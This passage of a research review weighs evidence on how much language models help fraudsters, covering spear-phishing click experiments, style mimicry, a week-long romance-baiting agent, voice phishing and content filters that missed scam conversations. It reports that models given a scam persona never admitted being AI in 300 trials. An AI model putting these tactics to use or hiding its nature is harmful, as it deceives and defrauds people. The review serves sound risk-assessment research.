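Czybik and colleagues think it more likely that the models made poor use of long profiles. They compared the wording of the source material, the profiles and the emails. When there was little information, the models tended to copy it. When there was more, they paraphrased, left out details and went off topic. For the best-documented people, 70% of the emails shared almost none of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 65% for the least-documented people.

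These differences fit the explanation but are small compared with a halving of the click rate. The measure of word reuse is also hard to interpret. The typical email to the best-documented people reused 17% of the words in their profile, compared with 18% for everyone else. But their profiles were longer, so their emails may have contained at least as much personal material.

The human-written emails are stronger evidence that the problem was the models. The researcher wrote to a random sample of the people who had public information available about them, using the same kind of material, and got more than twice the automated click rate, so the information could support much better emails than the small models wrote. Choosing one or two facts that matter to the recipient may be more useful than collecting many, and a stronger model might choose better. In a small trial with consenting people,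 ChatGPT compiled better profiles than the small models did, but the researchers did not test whether this led to more clicks.

The models did best against the staff they had found the least about, so removing some details from a long online profile may offer little protection.

### Why the two experiments disagree about human experts

At the German university, the human writer's click rate was 2.3 times the automated system's, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 3.4. In the volunteer experiment, the experts' click rate was about the same as the model's, with a ratio of 1.0 and a plausible range of 0.6 to 1.7. The ranges barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

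The clearest difference between the experiments is that the university's writer researched every recipient, if only for five minutes, while the experts in the other experiment sent everyone the same email. That makes the university experiment the more direct test of whether a model can replace a human spear-phisher. But it used only one human writer, and another expert might have done better or worse.

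The models also differed. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best commercial models of 2024, whereas Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. All of them are far weaker than the models of December 2026, so the human lead at the university may well have shrunk or disappeared, though neither experiment can show whether it has.

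The better models also had better information. Because the volunteers had supplied their university and field, the system could usually find the right person even if the name was common. Heiding and colleagues judged its profiles accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and it described the wrong person in only 4%. The university system read only the first five search results for an email address, and it sometimes combined details from people with similar names.

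Recruitment and warnings probably explain much of why 54% of the volunteers clicked on automated emails but only 10% of the university staff did. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails based on their interests, and many must have been students or researchers who would welcome an offer of research work. The university had warned its staff about the exercise and told them to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers' rate might have been even higher if all of them had read their email. In the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up, either by clicking or by claiming their gift card or donation within a week.

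Warnings would less obviously change the ratio between human and automated emails. They might if warned readers are more likely to notice a wrong detail or an odd invitation, because the small models probably made more of these mistakes than the human writer. Neither experiment changed one factor at a time, so we can't say how much each factor contributed.

The results are compatible, however. Emails that a strong model tailors to each recipient can do about as well as a single email an expert writes for everyone, while a small model's tailored emails do much worse than an expert's tailored emails. An attacker might still prefer the small model, because it produced 330 clicks at a cost of about three cents per email, while the researcher spent nearly 12 hours getting 24 clicks.

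### Emails based on Instagram posts

University web pages mostly contain professional information. Social media can also reveal friends, hobbies, trips and moods, which might make phishing emails more persuasive. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites earlier research in which adding information from a person's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%.

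Researchers collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five models write almost 18,000 emails to the account holders. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024. For ethical reasons, the researchers never sent the emails and instead paid 70 Americans to rate screenshots. Half the raters saw emails from the models, half saw real phishing emails, and all of them saw some harmless business emails.

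On a scale from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious), the models' emails scored 2.75 on average and the real phishing emails 4.44. Raters found the models' emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones, which scored 3.11 in the same group.

These ratings are much weaker evidence than clicks. The raters read emails addressed to strangers, so they could judge whether a message seemed personal but not whether its details were true. The models made up most of the details. A typical email named between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and the like, but only one or two facts came from the target's own posts. The target might have spotted an invented friend or event that a stranger would accept. In addition, the harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and a stranger's old office correspondence can look odd out of context.

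The real phishing emails were also an easy baseline. They came from a database of phishing reports, so at least one recipient or organisation had already recognised each of them as phishing. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used language models to select the spear-phishing emails, and the models classified 66% of a sample of 6,000 as spear phishing. But the models rated only 8.6% of the selected emails as personalised, so most of the baseline was closer to generic phishing.

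Comparing the models' own emails with each other gives a better indication of what personalisation does. Of the 10 emails that raters found most suspicious, 7 were weakly personalised, compared with 2 of the 10 they found least suspicious. This suggests that personal detail makes an email seem less suspicious. But the same raters judged both suspiciousness and personalisation, and someone who already trusts an email may be more inclined to call it personal.

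The study also supports the idea that a few facts are enough. Most of the useful information about a person appeared in the first handful of posts, and the researchers concluded that an attacker would need only 10 to 15 posts. This fits the German university result, where longer profiles did not lead to more clicks.

### How 54% became an industry statistic

The experiment on 101 volunteers has become the best-known evidence on AI phishing, largely because security companies repeated two of its numbers. The model's emails and those crafted by human experts both had a click rate of 54%, while the adapted spam had a rate of 12%. CrowdStrike, one of the security companies, wrote that AI-generated emails in a 2024 study had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for "human-crafted phishing attempts". A person may well have written the original spam, so CrowdStrike's wording is not strictly false,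 but most readers would conclude that the model's emails had more than four times the click rate of emails written by skilled people.

The law firm Morgan Lewis repeated the comparison in *Key takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025* (August 2025). It cites the 54% and 12% as evidence that the methods criminals now use are "significantly more effective than traditional methods", although both figures came from university volunteers rather than real attacks.

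The figures reached a much larger audience in October 2025 through Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes the report's click rates of 54% for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12% for "standard attempts", along with its claim that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues. The profitability figure comes from their economic model, and Microsoft could not have observed it by monitoring email, so Microsoft very likely took all three from the preprint.

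Readers could easily take the 54% to mean, wrongly, that Microsoft had observed more than half of its customers' employees clicking on AI phishing emails. Much of the data in Microsoft (2025) comes from the company's own threat monitoring and incident response teams, and Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) describes the report as covering trends from July 2024 through June 2025. PC Gamer reported that most of the data came from that period.

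Microsoft also gave inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. It called the 54% a 4.5-fold increase in a summary document, but described AI-driven phishing as three times more effective than traditional campaigns on its web page for the report. Only the first figure matches 54% against 12%, and that ratio comes from 17 clicks among 52 volunteers, half of whom had received the adapted spam. When 3,177 employees of the German university received automated spear-phishing emails, about one in ten clicked.

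## Can a model pass for a particular person in writing?

Style mimicry makes a message read as if its supposed sender wrote it, whereas personalisation tailors the message to its recipient. People imitated each other's writing long before language models. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. He deceived some of the recipients for a time, but forensic linguists could tell their writing apart because Debbie used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

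An imitation can fool one judge but not another. Researchers have tested models' imitations on authorship software, strangers, and people who know the supposed sender.

### Software, strangers and acquaintances

Authorship-verification software estimates whether two texts have the same author. Several studies use LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to turn any text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same person. The distance between two lists measures how differently the texts are written. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) uses product reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers to set a cut-off for judging imitations. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, two by different people were 0.37 apart, and a cut-off of about 0.26 separated the groups best. An imitation passes if its distance from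 the target's real reviews is below that cut-off.

Zeng and Nini convert each program's score into a likelihood ratio, which is how forensic scientists usually express evidence. The ratio is the probability of the score if the texts share an author, divided by its probability if they don't. A ratio well above 1 supports a shared author, one well below 1 supports different authors, and one near 1 supports neither.

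Strangers can judge whether a text sounds human and fits what they have been shown of the person. Acquaintances can also notice when the text lacks a habit that strangers never knew about. But acquaintances know facts about the person too, so their verdicts are not purely about style.

In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to make a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, imitate the volunteer in several ways. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the same answers, which included both the volunteer's own and the imitations. The strangers had only a short profile of the volunteer to go on. The friends picked the real answers most often. The strangers significantly preferred one method's imitations to the real answers, though that method was among the least convincing to the friends. The study had only one volunteer, but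 an earlier study of public figures had a similar result. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), participants' ratings of authenticity had almost no relation to whether the model's answer resembled what the person had actually said.

### Imitating everyday writers from a few samples

Fraudsters mostly need to imitate ordinary people, whose writing style a model is unlikely to have learned in training. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 400 such people. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write that text in the person's style. Verification software then compared the result with the original. The researchers also ran four of the models without samples.

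| Genre | Accepted as same author, no samples | Accepted as same author, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The software accepted 85% of the imitation emails even when the model had no samples of the person's writing. Providing samples raised this by only about 11 points, to 96%. Each imitation covered the same content as the original, so the software was probably responding to the subject and to the general form of office email.

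Samples appeared to help more in another of the study's tests. Software picked the five people most likely to have written each email from 150 candidates. The target was among them for 27–29% of the emails written without samples, 56–62% of those written with samples, and 80% of real emails. The models evidently picked up some, but not all, of a person's style from five samples, and giving them as many as ten made little difference.

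Zeng and Nini also had GPT-4o imitate people from the Enron email archive, but got nearly the opposite result. They tried four ways of prompting the model and tested its emails, text messages and tweets with six verification programs, which mostly rejected them. The most likely reason for the difference is that Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a single text by somebody else in each target's style, so it could not benefit from writing about the same topic as the target. They agree with Wang and colleagues that email is easier to imitate, since the programs were least confident when rejecting emails and most confident when rejecting tweets.

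Some of the programs rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because people repeat their favourite words and phrases, while the model varied its wording too much. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found a similar pattern with 50 bloggers and the open-weight model Qwen 3. LUAR's similarity score was 0.76 for posts by the same blogger and 0.63 for posts by two unrelated bloggers, but only about 0.5 for an imitation and its target.

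The software may be reacting to signs of machine writing that a human reader would overlook, so a random blogger wouldn't necessarily fool the target's friends better than the model would. Sawant also had a second language model judge whether texts shared an author. It attributed 36% of one method's imitations to the target, but only 30% of the target's own posts. Its scores for individual style traits had almost no correlation with LUAR's scores, so a developer could report success or failure by choosing the measure.

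Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models, available in January 2026, on 100 Amazon reviewers. They chose reviewers with unusually consistent styles and gave the models three of each person's reviews. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast's 1.5%. No imitations by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2 passed.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, while a comparison of the reviewers' own reviews with each other found 58. A forensic linguist would call this plagiarism rather than mimicry, but a fraudster wouldn't care, and a manager's stock phrases might reassure a colleague. However, copying works best when the old sentences suit the new message, and the manager may have sent few emails asking to change a supplier's bank details.

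These 2026 results largely confirm what Wang and colleagues found for informal writing, but they come from simple prompting and from models weaker than those of December 2026. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks with open-weight models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time.

Fine-tuning, the extra training described earlier, also seems to help. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) concluded that prompting alone could not reproduce a literary author's style, while fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that marked the text as AI-written. But fine-tuning takes far more text, on average 583 times as much as prompting in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which fine-tuned GPT-4o on the work of 30 living authors.

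### Fooling people who know the sender

Fine-tuning may need much less for chat messages. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them. Each participant chatted for three minutes at a time with either the real person or a model, then said which it was.

| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
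| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full message history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

All the models in the table could also look up facts from the person's past messages. Without these lookups, the best Llama model still passed 42% of the time, so most of its success came from the fine-tuning. The prompted models tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that anyone can download, and the training cost less than $5 per person, so the main obstacle for a criminal would be getting the person's messages.

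The participants knew they might be talking to a model, which made them suspicious enough to reject the real person 29% of the time. Someone who gets an ordinary-looking message from a friend has less reason to doubt it. On the other hand, a three-minute chat gives an impostor little time to make a mistake.

None of this shows uplift over a human impostor. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in including human impostors. Groups of three friends first played a text game in which one friend questioned the other two and had to work out which was impersonating the other. The questioner got it right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is no better than guessing. Questioners who got it wrong were 72% confident on average.

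The researchers then had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and an autobiography. His friends and colleagues chose the model over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds. When the real author played against the model, they chose him in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing, so the model may have been a better or worse impostor than a friend. The game also made impersonation easier by giving the players an imaginary emergency to discuss, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. In the games between friends, players could lose their prize money for asking personal questions unrelated to the emergency, whereas an employee who doubts a message can ask anything.

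For BEC, the most relevant test would use emails and readers who know the sender. *Panza* (2024) tested a fine-tuned writing assistant this way. Readers familiar with each author rated real and generated emails as credible or suspicious, knowing that some came from a computer. The study concluded that a fine-tuned model could write emails that such readers would accept as the author's own.

### Personalised text messages

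A fraudster who poses as a bank or a library only needs to sound like a plausible human sender. Francia, Hansen and colleagues tested this with 25 people in a pilot study, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2026). Each person received 12 printed text messages based on their job, hobbies or social media posts. GPT-4 wrote half of the messages, and students wrote the rest, with about 15 minutes to write up to four.

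Participants ranked the messages and marked the point above which they would click. They would have clicked on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then mentioned AI for the first time and asked which messages it had written. Participants were right 156 times out of 300 (52%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

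Two-thirds of GPT-4's messages contained emojis, compared with 2% of the students', but most participants missed this strong clue. Of the five who mentioned emojis when explaining their answers, three took them as a sign of a human author. Software, by contrast, could still distinguish the two sets of messages after the researchers removed the emojis and evened out the lengths.

The pilot had a weak human baseline, since the students were novices in a hurry, and it measured only what people said they would do. It also didn't test style mimicry, because GPT-4 had no samples of anyone's writing to copy. But the participants' reasons suggest what mimicry might add. An unfamiliar or inconsistent sender made messages suspicious to 68% of them, while 40% mentioned style, sometimes as a point in a message's favour. One participant noticed that a message used their boss's name but said of the sender's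 introduction, "that doesn't sound like my boss".

### How much style matters in business email compromise

In business email compromise, a message sent from a hacked account may continue a real conversation about a real invoice, so the employee who receives it may have little reason to look closely at how it is written.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* gives some idea of how well phishing works when it relies on the sender's apparent identity, without mimicking anyone's writing. In the experiment, 9,129 employees of a large American university received simulated phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the institution. GPT-4 wrote half of the templates and a communications professional wrote the other half from the same instructions. The table shows the share of all recipients who clicked.

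| Apparent sender and topic | Human-written | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| A university address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unknown colleague, with a job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Neither writer of the generic supervisor emails tried to imitate a particular supervisor's writing, but about a fifth of recipients still clicked. Around 11% entered data, regardless of which writer's email they received. Changing the sender and topic made a more than fourfold difference, while changing the writer made a clear difference only for the eclipse email. We can't separate the effect of the sender from that of the topic, and some employees had coincidentally just discussed professional development with their supervisor.

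In a follow-up survey, employees who had entered data gave an average of 4.77 out of 5 when asked whether the internal address had influenced their trust, though only 34 of 463 replied. Several said they had also looked at the wording, but mostly for errors, a check that a fluent generic email would pass.

Real attackers, too, seem to have succeeded without imitating a particular person's writing. The same paper cites an analysis by Ho and colleagues of 113 million emails from 92 organisations, made before models like GPT-4 existed. Most criminals who had taken over an employee's account sent generic phishing messages from it, and they still compromised many other accounts.

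The short length of a typical BEC message also limits how much style can contribute. Sawant tested how well LUAR could tell real bloggers apart. It scored a same-author pair higher than a different-author pair 76% of the time when each side of the pair had one post, and 96% of the time when each side had five. The posts averaged about 200 words. A two-line request to pay an invoice would give software, and presumably a colleague, much less to work with.

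None of these studies tested whether imitating a manager's style makes an employee more likely to approve a payment. They measured software scores, guesses about identity, clicks and data entry. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on how workplace details affect model-written phishing, asked people what they would do about messages they knew were simulated. Approving a payment is more serious than clicking a link, and may require a second person's approval or a phone call, where imitating someone's writing would not help.

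Mimicry would probably matter most when the criminal has no access to the real account, because the message then comes from an unfamiliar address and a wary recipient may look for other signs that it is genuine. In the ratings that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected for model-written emails, suspicion fell as the sender seemed more credible, about as strongly as it fell with personalisation. But a criminal without access also lacks the samples of the executive's writing that a model would need to learn from, unless the executive has published a lot or the emails have leaked. A criminal with access has years of sent mail to use as samples, but needs mimicry much less.

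## Can a model keep up a deception over days of conversation?

Romance and investment fraud take many messages, so an experiment that sends one email and counts clicks tests only the start of the fraud. Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages: first contact (Hook), weeks or months of daily conversation (Line), and the fake investment (Sinker). In the last stage, criminals often let the victim withdraw a small "profit" before pressing for larger sums.

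Executive impersonation is faster, but its success can also depend on the second or third message. An employee who gets an odd payment request may ask which invoice it's for, and a wrong answer could end the fraud. Click rates don't show how well a model handles these later messages. It might write an excellent opening email and contradict itself two days later, or write an ordinary one and be very engaging in the conversation that follows.

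### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on the middle stage, where the scammer builds trust. They recruited volunteers from one researcher's university and its networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2025, with the older GPT-4o summarising earlier conversations. The volunteers believed both were people.

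Both partners followed a similar plan, which the researchers based on real scammers' playbooks but kept platonic. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. An ordinary chatbot would have given itself away by replying instantly in perfect paragraphs and never starting a conversation, so the researchers built software around the model to handle timing, informal style and memory.

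At the end of the week, the 22 people who finished the study rated both partners on standard questionnaires about trust and connection. The model's overall score was higher (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The model led most clearly on emotional trust, such as whether participants felt they could confide in their partner. Its lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076). Reliability may matter more once money is involved, because an investor has to believe the money will come back.

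On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded about ten participants (46%) and the human about four (18%). The same people received both requests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many agreed to both. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both.

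The requests weren't identical either. The human recommended a puzzle app, and the model recommended a productivity app. Two days earlier, the model's persona had mentioned helping to improve that app, which made trying it a favour to a friend. This story may explain part of the model's lead.

The human partners were also a weak baseline. Real scam workers have months of practice, and their managers punish them for missing quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that their human partners probably did worse than professionals would. However, a professional may handle dozens of conversations at once, which leaves little attention for each victim. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the model, and one described its company as "almost addictive". If people trusted the model more because it was more attentive, that would still be uplift for a criminal, who otherwise needs workers to provide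 that attention.

Participants had more reason to trust their partners than most people have to trust a stranger's text. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study, and participants had agreed to talk to them every day, so the experiment can't show how many people would have ignored the first message or lost interest on the second day. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, all for reasons of time or interest, according to the researchers. Everyone had both kinds of partner, so the withdrawals don't obviously favour either.

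Some participants briefly suspected that the model was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. The model recovered from forgetting a participant's name by apologising for being forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the model left clues people could have noticed if they had had a reason to look, so a victim who knows about AI scams might be harder to fool.

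The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 model could stay in character for a week and get people to like it. It is much weaker evidence that the model would outperform a professional scammer or could keep up the deception for three months. The models of December 2026 are far stronger, which makes a longer deception more plausible, but the experiment did not test a deception longer than a week.

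### What scam workers said about their own use of models

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. Most of the 115 low-level workers were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The finding that 87% of staff handle first contact and trust-building comes from a single division in Myanmar, but dividing the work into stages seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 interviewees described systematic handovers between stages.

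The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to talk to several victims at once. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample. Several may have worked in the same compounds, so their unanimous answers don't mean every compound uses ChatGPT.

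No one reported a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access to a model.

These answers also change the baseline. If workers already use ChatGPT to write their replies, replacing them with a fully automated agent might increase persuasiveness less than replacing people who write alone.

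### Why filters missed the conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether three content filters could detect romance-baiting. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations between a scammer and a victim, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. They ran every message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, and counted a conversation as flagged by a filter if that filter flagged any message in it.

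None of the filters correctly identified a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%, but the researchers judged every flag to be a false alarm. In one case, a filter mistook affectionate teasing for harassment.

We can learn little about romance scams in particular from the failure of OpenAI's and Google's filters. Both look mainly for toxic language, and they also missed all 500 tax and online-shopping scams in the same test. Llama Guard is a better test because its categories include non-violent crime. It flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the shopping scams.

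Tax scammers threaten people and demand payment, which a filter can detect. The romance conversations covered only the first two stages, so they ended before the scammer would have tried to get money. Their messages look much like those between friends and couples. The main falsehood is about who is writing, and a filter that has only the text can't check that.

A more sensitive filter would also flag more honest conversations. If one friendly conversation in 10,000 were a scam, a filter that caught 90% of scams but wrongly flagged 1% of honest conversations would flag about 110 honest conversations for every scam it caught.

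Gressel and colleagues recommend looking at where a conversation is heading instead of judging each message separately. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) applies this idea to scam phone calls. In one example, a caller posing as customer service offers a coupon and then sends a link to an app. One forecast of a payment request rises from 0.30 at the greeting to 0.99 at the link, before the caller has mentioned a payment. In another, the caller demands a ransom in the opening lines, which the forecast misses because there is no earlier conversation to base a forecast on.

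Romance-baiting scams involve plenty of conversation before the request for money, but a senior worker usually takes over for that final stage. The company whose model wrote the friendly messages might therefore never see the request. It could still notice one customer running dozens of similar relationships, but the filter test did not cover this kind of account monitoring.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the scam agent's persona and asked them in several ways whether they were AIs. In 300 trials, no model admitted that it was.

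### Phone calls and cloned voices

A phone scammer has to answer questions and objections within seconds. Tech.co's *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a “Significant Surge”* cites an industry report in which 11% of computer intrusions in 2025 began with interactive voice phishing, compared with 6% for email phishing. Those figures don't separate AI callers from human ones.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested an automated caller that used GPT-4 Turbo to generate its words and a separate program to speak them. They paid 240 people to play a company secretary and answer three calls, one of which was an attempt to extract a secret. They gave successive groups stronger warnings. The table shows how many people in each group of 20 disclosed the secret, calculated from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

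| Warning | Chief executive's phone number | Social security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't share confidential information | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Examples of what not to share | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Callers have deceived the company before | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

In total, 124 people (52%) disclosed a secret. The secrets were fictional, and the participants' job was to help callers, so real employees would probably be more careful with their own passwords. The experiment had no human caller for comparison, so it can't show uplift. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 politely deferred the request by offering to pass it on or asking the caller to send an email, and a more persistent attacker might have followed up.

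The caller's voice was not very convincing. When told the callers were AIs, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. At least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed a secret must have been in this group, even if everyone outside it also disclosed one. Some may have exaggerated in hindsight, but it seems that many people will give information to a machine if its request sounds legitimate. People who found the voice more realistic were only slightly more likely to disclose a secret (a correlation of 0.195, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

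*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment that sent automated scam calls, varied in several ways, to 3,000 university employees who did not know about the study. In a comparison that changed only the voice, a recorded threat of a tax lawsuit tricked an estimated 2 of 300 people when a synthetic voice read it and 6 of 300 when a person did, a difference that could be chance. Changing the story made a larger difference. With a synthetic voice and a local phone number, the tax threat tricked an estimated 6 of 300 people, while a message about withheld wages tricked 21 of 300. The calls took place in 2017 and involved no language model, but the results suggest that a model could add more by choosing a good story than by sounding human.

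A much larger study is consistent with this, although it did not involve live calls. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a call, usually a scam, and asked how they would respond. Across the AI scams, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The summary *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports that the highest rate was 36.1%, for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress. But a human-voiced appeal for donations reached 32.6%, so an emotional story can work almost as well without a cloned voice.

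In the same study, ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than ratings of how human the caller sounded. People already inclined to help may have rated the caller as more persuasive for that reason, which weakens this evidence. In follow-up interviews by Heiding and colleagues, some people said they found the AI calls more suspicious as audio than as text, so an imperfect voice can make a good script less effective.

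A cloned voice probably helps a scam most when the victim knows the person being impersonated, but the participants in the survey did not hear their own sisters. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real one about 80% of the time. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), seven pairs of relatives or friends tried scam calls that combined a cloned voice with a trusted phone number. The study found the combination highly persuasive, but it relied on participants' accounts and had too few people to estimate a success rate.

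Cloning a voice doesn't require a language model. Notebookcheck distinguishes text-to-speech, where a program reads text aloud, from voice conversion, where a person talks and software changes only the sound of the voice. TechNewsWorld reports that the security company NCC Group used real-time voice cloning in tests on real organisations and got staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. If human testers did the talking, as they would with voice conversion, these results show how a cloned voice can help a skilled caller, but not that a model could have handled the conversation.

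### From trust to payment

A victim's trust in agreeing to install a free app may also predict whether they would pay, although sending someone your savings is far riskier. The gangs assign most of their workers to weeks of friendly conversation, which would make little sense if it did not make victims more likely to pay. The app request also resembles a step in the real scam, in which victims install a fake investment platform. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists handle the final stage because it requires improvisation and a close reading of the victim's emotions, so a model would only need to get the victim ready for the handover, not ask for the money itself.

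The best evidence on the other side comes from real payments. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers and others to human callers. Borrowers stayed on the line with the AI long enough to have a conversation, but they were much less likely to pay. On the first call borrowers answered, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower with an AI caller than with a human, and the share who repaid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also more likely to break a promise made to an AI than one made to a human.

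The lender's AI was upgraded in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. A scammer's model could avoid this disadvantage by passing for human. They cite an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which AI callers sold an attractive loan offer as well as proficient human callers did, but succeeded 80% less often when they first disclosed that they were AIs. At least until the victim tries to withdraw the money, a fake investment also looks more like an attractive offer than an overdue bill.

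The debt experiment offers some support for the idea of a handover, because the early AI calls did little lasting damage to collections. After five days, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. People then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. However, these borrowers owed a real debt to a company they knew, so the human callers did not depend on trust that the AI had built.

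People may also trust a scammer without paying. One victim told Gressel and colleagues about refusing to invest for a long time despite an established online relationship. The scammer praised the victim's caution, asked for help managing an account, and talked about a future together before the victim gradually gave in. A model that is good at friendship might be poor at this kind of pressure, or might attract lonely people who enjoy the conversation but never invest.

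The model could lose some of its advantage at this stage and still be useful to a gang. If it really does get 46% of people to comply and a human gets 18%, the people it persuades could be only 40% as likely to pay as those the human persuades, and the gang would still have about the same number of paying victims.

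## What can tests without human targets show?

Experiments on people take months to prepare, and a developer about to release a model wants an answer sooner. Many evaluations therefore leave out the human victim. Some grade how much a model helps a would-be fraudster. Others have the model try to deceive a second language model playing the victim. Simpler tests ask people or another model to rate the model's messages. Researchers can repeat all of these tests cheaply on every new model, but they then have to argue that the grades, the simulated victim's responses or the ratings are evidence about real fraud.

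### Grading the help a model gives

The UK AI Security Institute's study, discussed earlier, is the most detailed test of this kind. Mai and colleagues worked with police and policy experts to write requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, a form of BEC. They divided each crime into six stages: planning, researching targets, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up. Each test conversation contained twelve requests, two per stage. The researchers fixed the wording in advance, which makes the models easy to compare, but a real criminal would adapt their requests to the model's answers.

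The fourteen models, mostly from 2025, produced 20,088 evaluations, and the team ran each one five times. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on two six-point scales. Actionability measures how ready an answer is for use in a crime, and information access measures how much it improves on what a web search would provide. The shares for a score of 3 are calculated from the other two rows.

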